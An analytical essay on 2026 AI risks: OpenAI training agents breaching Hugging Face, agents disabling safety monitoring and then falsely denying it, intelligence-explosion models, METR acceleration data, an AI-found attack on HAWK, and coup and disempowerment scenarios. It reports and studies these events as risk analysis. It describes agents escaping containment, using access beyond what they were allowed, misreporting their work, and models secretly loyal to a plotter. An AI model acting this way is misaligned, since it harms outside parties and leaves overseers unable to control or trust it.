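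After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this propensity could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. This is strong evidence that the agents' skill did not make the attack inevitable. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells those products, and "could fall" does not specify how often the reduction is that large.

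OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Wanting a high test score for itself too much doesn't fully explain each agent's behavior, because many of them volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that the others could learn something. One agent with plenty of computing budget left hesitated before agreeing to end its run early: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Unlike Russell's coffee robot, these agents had taken on a shared project that could continue without them, so they had less reason to keep themselves running.

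The agents gathered resources, as instrumental convergence would predict. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure. But some agents objected to certain actions. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. Another refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. These objections rarely made much difference, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

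### Could weaker agents have done it?

Giving weaker models the same impossible tasks, instructions and access would test the capability diagnosis directly. If they tried to get out and failed, greater capability would explain why the July agents succeeded. If they never tried, the newer models would differ from them in what they tend to do as well as in capability.

The events of May are a rough substitute for that experiment. On 8 May an agent in training could not open some files it needed, tried to reach the internet through the server, and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly with information from the message board. So agents were trying to get out before any of them could. But the later agents could draw on more attempts and shared notes, so they were not necessarily more skilled individually.

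Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. METR judges that by working together, the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Developers who test one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what thousands of copies can do.

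The difference between the two models is harder to interpret. Nearly all the attackers ran on the internal model, although OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. The internal model's training in persistence and collaboration may have made it more capable of such an attack, more inclined to join one, or both. OpenAI may also have run many more copies of it.

The quality of the defences also mattered. The agents found working credentials that were publicly exposed, and OpenAI had let the test continue after earlier warnings. The July agents were skilled enough to find several previously unknown software flaws, so they do not quite fit the scenarios in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, but a more careful company would have relied less on luck to stop them.

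The evidence supports both the capability diagnosis and the goal diagnosis. The agents looked for a way to cheat because of their training, and their combined ability let them turn the cheating into a breach of another company. Less capable agents with the same habits would have resembled the agent of 8 May, which harmed no one outside OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

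### OpenAI's other incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Information Age reported in November that one of the agents had breached an Australian portal for Medicare data in June, and that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but said the incident was "completely unacceptable".

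On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Over-persistence is a reasonable guess about why an agent would remove an obstacle, but it explains the false denial less well, because the obstacle was already gone by then. The denial might have been a simple error, since models often misreport their own work, or it might have been an attempt to avoid correction. "Benign" is also an odd word for over-persistence, because an agent that means no harm can still disable a system that would have caught its next mistake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent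 too, and METR found that they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

### Why the breach was not loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in real software, kept an operation going for days and organised hundreds of participants without human direction. This weakens the February judgement, because several of the abilities that would make an AI hard to control appeared together outside a laboratory exercise.

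But the breach did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The agents had run programs on other companies' machines, but the models directing them were still running on OpenAI's computers. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the internal model and models closely related to it.

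That containment was partly luck, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Stopping the agents also did not undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server, and used them to regain administrator access.

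*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, warns that more capable systems might keep operating outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. If agents could do that, their developer could no longer end an attack by switching off its own computers.

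## Automated AI research and the fear that capability will outrun control

OpenAI took eight weeks from the day its agents first reached the internet to work out that they had attacked Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI might one day advance further in eight weeks than it now does in a year. They call this an intelligence explosion, a term from I. J. Good, and define it as AI-driven research speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less.

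Their paper is the clearest recent academic statement of the worry about capability. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio; Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Although AI companies can gain from making their products sound powerful, the paper is unlikely to be an advertisement for Pachocki's and Clark's employers, because it calls on governments to inspect such companies and consider slowing them down.

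### How AI could speed up its own development

Companies improve AI with better hardware and better software, which here includes data and training methods as well as code. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats.

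The first half of this loop is well under way. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the automated workforce could number 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would equal 20 million days of research, and the range allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes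 that AI has reached expert level, that it costs no more to run than it does now, and that no computing power is used to serve customers.

Having a thousand times as many researchers could speed up progress greatly, though not a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with the reverse case, in which progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth of their present researchers.

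The loop needs AI systems that are good at their jobs, and it doesn't require anything to malfunction. Systems that kept spoiling experiments would slow it down.

### Whether improvements get harder to find

In most fields, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI progress would accelerate only if the automated workforce grew fast enough to make up for this. Economists describe this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

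In a simplified model, software quality equals the total research done so far raised to the power *r*, and the size of the automated workforce is proportional to software quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce is also twice as large, so it does a given amount of research in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

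If *r* is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last. With twice the workforce, it takes 0.79 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 14.6 months |

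Researchers have only rough estimates of *r*. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of them, the 90% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability) extends below 1, so the data favour acceleration but do not rule out a slowdown.

The paper's own model separates how much extra researchers speed up the work (λ) from how quickly new ideas get harder to find (β), and *r* is λ divided by β. The simplified model sets λ to 1. With the average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, compared with 82% in the simplified model for the same *r*. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software progress alone, and calculate that progress would be ten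 times faster than today after about a year and a half.

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though the paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. This may be because computing power was also growing quickly during the period the data cover, and the estimate attributes some of its effects to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make *r* look higher than it is, but they also list reasons the true value might be higher than the estimates. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

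Both models also break down if we extend them far enough. With *r* at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Computing power, data and time

Diminishing returns are only one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss, and the models above ignore the other three.

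AI research needs computing power for experiments, and the evidence is mixed on whether this need would prevent an explosion. If researchers can learn what works in the largest models only by running experiments of nearly the same size, the experiments must grow with the models. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then run only a few at a time, and most of its millions of automated researchers would be waiting. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible in that case. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-sized training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better prediction methods might make most of the large experiments unnecessary. Chan and colleagues say that only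 more data will settle the question.

Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works because a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, whereas checking an answer in biology may require an experiment that takes months.

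Research tasks that AI cannot do would also limit how much it speeds up progress. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks and AI learns to do nine weeks of that work almost instantly. The project would then take about a week, a tenfold speed-up, but it could not get much faster while people still had to do the rest. Such a bottleneck can therefore stop progress from accelerating indefinitely and still leave it far faster than it is now. Theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues finds that automation could in principle advance quickly enough to overcome these bottlenecks, but there is no good evidence about which tasks will resist automation.

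Finally, some processes take time regardless of who manages them. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods could shorten the training itself, but it's unclear how much either would help.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion fits the existing evidence, and that AI has not yet made research productive enough to set one off. The evidence supports this modest claim. They calculated the figure of a year and a half by assuming full automation and removing three of the four frictions, so it should not be read as a forecast.

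### Three dangers of very fast progress

Chan and colleagues fear three results of an intelligence explosion, and only one of them requires a misaligned system.

Society might not be able to adapt in time. Some threats can move as fast as software, but the defences against them cannot. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. In cybersecurity the two sides are better matched, because much of the defence is also software. The order of inventions matters too. If models that can help design a pathogen arrive before companies know how to prevent misuse, making them perfectly obedient will not help. Society might be able to manage the same advances if they were spread over 20 years.

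People could also lose oversight of AI. As they do less of the research themselves, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them, as happened to the hospital's planners. This can happen without a misaligned system, but the catastrophes that Chan and colleagues expect from it involve one. A misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors, for example by training them to share its goals, and the engineers who might once have caught this would no longer be reading the code.

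The third result is that existing checks on power stop working. They work only while no state, company or branch of government can out-think and out-plan all the others. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Rivals who foresaw this might threaten to attack first.

The paper also gives reasons for hope. AI could exceed people in a few areas, such as mathematics, long before it does in general, which would give society more warning. New technologies would still need physical experiments, materials and permits. AI might also speed up safety research, and competitors might catch up quickly enough to preserve a balance of power.

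Ordinary malfunction plays almost no part in these three dangers, except that people with less time to test a system will miss more of its faults. All three get worse when capability grows faster than people can respond.

### What 25 researchers said about automated research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers closer to this work for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had recently done so. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

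Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons resemble those of Chan and colleagues. Eighteen interviewees described automation as a risk that amplifies all the others. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

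The paper is less clear about concentrated power. The abstract lists it among the concerns participants raised most often, but in the detailed results it appears in only six interviews. The results on secrecy are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for their own use. In the detailed results, only half of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep such systems internal. The figures may count slightly different things, but the lower ones are safer to rely on.

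Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI, others through workshops on related subjects, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The sample was not random, and people who study self-improvement are more likely than most to think it important, so the 20 out of 25 figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole. One person sorted the interviews into themes without a second person checking the work, and Anthropic's model Claude classified the participants' positions for the paper's charts. The interviews are more useful for showing why researchers disagree than for estimating how many hold each view.

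### Why academics and company researchers disagree

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Many participants in both groups thought AI would learn to carry out research before it learned to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. One company researcher had repeatedly seen arguments about what AI would never do turn out wrong. Academics work among people who remember decades of broken promises about AI and who reward criticism. One said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, which have to impress investors. Neither group has an ideal environment for judging the question,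 so looking at specific claims is more useful.

One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking research ideas. The strongest version of that doubt now seems weaker. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced in November 2026 having used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But the student's main reason still applies, which was that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field. Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a promising research direction may take years to prove its worth.

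Recent tests support this distinction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Measuring how fast AI is improving

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A model with an eight-hour time horizon may finish an eight-hour task in much less time, and it cannot necessarily do every eight-hour job. The tasks mostly involve software and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people whose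 times METR uses are skilled but new to the project.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by more than a factor of two.

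Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether AI was causing the rapid improvement in the company's models. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9 times from Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

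The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic's reason is good if the evidence would speed up competitors, but the removal means the public has to take METR's judgement on trust.

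OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times Epoch's, though the figures cover different periods and sets of models. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, although some said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent.

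Even if the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, an intelligence explosion has not necessarily begun. Better tools can double researchers' speed once without causing any further acceleration. In an explosion, each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner, and a single comparison between two periods cannot show that.

### The sceptical reply from real work

The best reply to these measurements compares them with companies' own use of AI in research. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026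 than the benchmark trend would predict.

Naam adds that some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That conflicts with METR's view that AI was the main cause. METR saw data that the economists did not, but the data are not public, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

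The size of the gap depends heavily on the standard of success. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their time horizon at 50% reliability is therefore probably two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Researchers had expected a gap of roughly this size because someone who knows a project well works much faster than METR's contractors.

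OpenAI's data also show fast improvement. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is slower than METR's trend, under which the length would have nearly quadrupled. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could account for part of the increase.

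Naam's figures show that unreliability is holding AI research back. An agent that fails one time in five at a 16-minute task needs a person to check its work, and that person limits how fast the research can go. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. For now, ordinary malfunctions help prevent an intelligence explosion. If engineers make agents more reliable, they will reduce the danger from malfunctions but bring closer the danger that AI becomes too capable to control.

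### Whether oversight can keep up

Control could fall behind even without an explosion, if the amount of work AI does grows faster than people's ability to supervise it. Within 2026, the agent time that OpenAI's researchers ran per person per day rose 11-fold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days. Human effort on safety and alignment research at the company rose by 77% between January and September. These numbers measure different things, and safety researchers use agents too. But people cannot read everything the agents produce, so they will increasingly depend on other AI systems to do it. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

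Some researchers want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their models are improving. Governments could also prepare to limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit is meant to give people time to respond. Like the ban on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio called for in 2025, it would apply even if no system had misbehaved.

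The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about fixed limits of this kind, often called red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the abstract danger people worry about. A limit based on a benchmark score, for instance, might stop a harmless system and miss a dangerous one with a lower score. Another worried that a limit that comes too early could block useful research and one that comes too late would be useless. Sceptics of red lines often preferred mandatory reporting, which would at least let outsiders see how quickly a company's systems were improving while there was still time to act.

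## Harm from AI that does what it is told

Limiting the capability of well-behaved systems makes sense only if obedient AI can do serious harm. A thief might use such a system to break the codes that protect bank accounts, or a president might use one to stay in office without anybody's consent. Harm might also occur without a culprit, if millions of people use AI for ordinary purposes and find after some decades that they have little say in how their countries are run.

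### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature is data that proves who sent a message or runs a website. The signer makes it with a secret key. Anyone can check it, but nobody should be able to forge it without the key. Large quantum computers, if engineers can build them, could break most of the signature schemes people use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for new ones. One candidate was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). By the summer of 2026, HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

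On 28 July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised it on things like keeping track of its ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea too early, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

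HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could use it to attack HAWK. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that anyone could find, but the model found one.

Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

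The AI did what the researcher asked, and the only fault was in HAWK. Nobody was harmed, because no product used HAWK yet and Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the result very meaningful even though the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. That is a good reason to expect more results like it, since few people can do this kind of work and many codes have had too little scrutiny.

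### Who benefits when AI finds a flaw

Finding a weakness in a code takes the same skill whether a designer wants to fix it or a thief wants to exploit it, so a company can't give a model this skill without making it useful to thieves too. The company can restrict who uses the model or filter out suspicious requests, but filters also block defenders. Hugging Face discovered this when commercial models refused to help it study the attack on its own systems.

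Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a flaw in a code depends largely on when it is found. If experts find it before anyone uses the code, the designers lose a few years of work and everyone else is safer. If they find it afterwards, every bank, browser and phone that relies on the code needs an update, and a thief can exploit any that hasn't had one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* therefore considers this an excellent time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world is just choosing the codes that will replace its older ones. This advantage would disappear if AI undermined all the mathematical problems the new codes depend on. Signature schemes and other public-key methods rely on only a handful of such problems, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Ciphers that use a shared key are probably safer, because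 their designers deliberately made them messy.

Checking a claimed flaw can also take much longer than finding one. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. But after the same model spent a week improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that the result was correct. This delay hurts defenders more than attackers, because if an AI produces a thousand possible flaws, defenders have to find and repair all the real ones, whereas an attacker can try them until one works.

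Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need to decide what to do if a model finds a serious flaw in a code that people already use, but it leaves the question open. The company had not released Mythos Preview to the public at the time of the HAWK result. Once similar models are widely available, many criminal groups could raise $100,000, and the person using the model may not need to be a cryptographer.

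### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Code-breaking is unusually easy for AI to help with because all the work happens on a computer. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work with living cells and unfamiliar equipment. Engineered viruses were among the misuses that worried researchers most in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. One experiment has tested whether AI gives beginners the practical skills for this laboratory work.

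*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers gave them five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Everyone could search the internet. A randomly chosen 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

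Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seems to have helped with some of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, although chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

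The trial is therefore much better evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one. Its designers chose the number of participants expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put in writing. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so although people with AI ordered supplies sooner, they were no more likely to order the right ones.

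So ordinary malfunction was one reason capable models did not help beginners more, and better models will make fewer of these mistakes. The models in the trial are now well behind the best available. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since people may also get better at using AI. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, as a real attacker would. The trial shows that a model can score highly on biology tests without giving beginners dangerous skills, but not how long this will remain true.

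### Coups without soldiers

Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

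Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, that future AI systems more capable than people in most respects could remove this protection. If such systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a head of state could replace those people with AI loyal only to him. He would then no longer need the cooperation of people who could refuse, as the KGB unit did.

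The plotter might also be someone who builds the systems. An AI company's leaders could make a model secretly loyal to themselves and sell it to the armed forces. Military robots running it might pass every security test and then carry out a coup on the leaders' signal. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over. An intelligence explosion would make this easier.

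A government that bought robots secretly loyal to a coup plotter would consider them misaligned, but the plotter would not. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developer wants would not prevent such a coup, and would make the robots more reliable in carrying it out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies set and enforce rules against using AI in this way, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several institutions. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI could not give anyone control of all those systems.

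Some of these safeguards conflict with other safety measures. Much safety research aims to make AI obedient, but an AI that refuses to help with a coup has to disobey the person giving it orders. The conflict is only partial, because a robot can refuse to fire on a parliament and still let people switch it off. But the robot also has to let people retrain it, and a plotter with permission to do so could remove the refusal. Companies therefore also need to control who may change a model and make sure that no one can do so alone.

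If opposition parties, courts and legislatures have AI as good as the president's, he will find it harder to outmanoeuvre them. But each new group with access to a model that can break codes might misuse or lose it. Sharing the model with a few accountable institutions is a reasonable compromise, though someone has to choose them.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* doubts that a plotter's AI would stay obedient. The commenter argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily rely on people to control the AI while he is removing people from power. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to take power itself, and if it handed power to the plotter instead, that would be some evidence that its makers had succeeded in aligning it. The risk of losing control of the AI is a good reason for a plotter to hesitate, but people who attempt coups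 often take enormous risks, and the rest of the country would be no better off if the AI took power instead of the plotter.

The historical part of the argument is sound, since coups do fail when the people they depend on refuse to help. The rest is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist. The proposed safeguards are still worth adopting early, because a government that has already replaced its army with machines that follow its orders is unlikely to agree to them.

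### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose power without a coup, and so without a plotter whom others could try to stop. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this process in 2025 and named it gradual disempowerment. It is a version of the passive loss of control that the hospital's board experienced, but across a whole civilisation.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and at least the grudging consent of everyone else. Culture needs people to invent songs, stories and beliefs and pass them on, so ideas that are very bad for the people who hold them tend not to spread. If AI can do all of this better or more cheaply, institutions can thrive without people and lose one of their main reasons for treating them well.

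Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. Many political scientists think that governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Norway is a well-known exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

Suppose a hypothetical country's government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. An insurance company replaces most of its claims staff with AI that does the job better for a tenth of the cost, and its competitors have to do the same or lose their customers. Other industries follow. After 20 years, only 10% of the government's revenue comes from wages, and nearly all the rest comes from companies that run on AI. Total revenue has grown, so the government can pay everyone who has lost a job a comfortable income, and few people object.

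Ministries have meanwhile begun to use AI to draft laws and assess claims, because it is faster and fairer than their officials were. AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, since people prefer it. Then voters ask for larger payments, which would mean higher taxes on the companies. The companies say they will move abroad. Workers could once have responded by going on strike, but people without jobs can't do that. Ministers still have to win elections, but their revenue, their advice and most of what voters read now come from businesses that would lose money under the tax, so they leave the payments unchanged. A few years later, when a neighbouring country cuts its own payments to attract those businesses, the ministers cut theirs too.

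In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every AI system does its job. Chin derives a shorter and harsher sequence of events from it, in which capable AI spreads widely, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from losing economic value to losing political influence. Pensioners do not work, yet governments in many countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Losing economic value would therefore not be enough to disempower people while their votes still counted, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument has to include culture and the state as well as the economy. A vote matters much less if the voter's information comes from systems that serve someone else, and if the government could ignore the election result without needing any person's help.

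### Would people notice and correct course?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on an AI safety forum, objects that people with aligned AI would be well placed to look after themselves, because they could ask it where events were leading and what to do. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might do better on all three counts and give people more effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. The post guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or from extreme concentration of power. One reason it gives for being less worried is that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas by the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it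 may be too late to respond.

Defenders of the argument reply that noticing a problem is not enough if everyone is competing. Suppose two countries with equally large economies both have AI that gives honest advice. One requires people to check every important decision, and its economy grows by 5% a year. The other drops the checks, and its economy grows by 10% a year. After 15 years the second economy is twice as large as the first, and its army may be too. The first country's AI can explain exactly what is happening, but the country must still either give up the checks or fall further behind.

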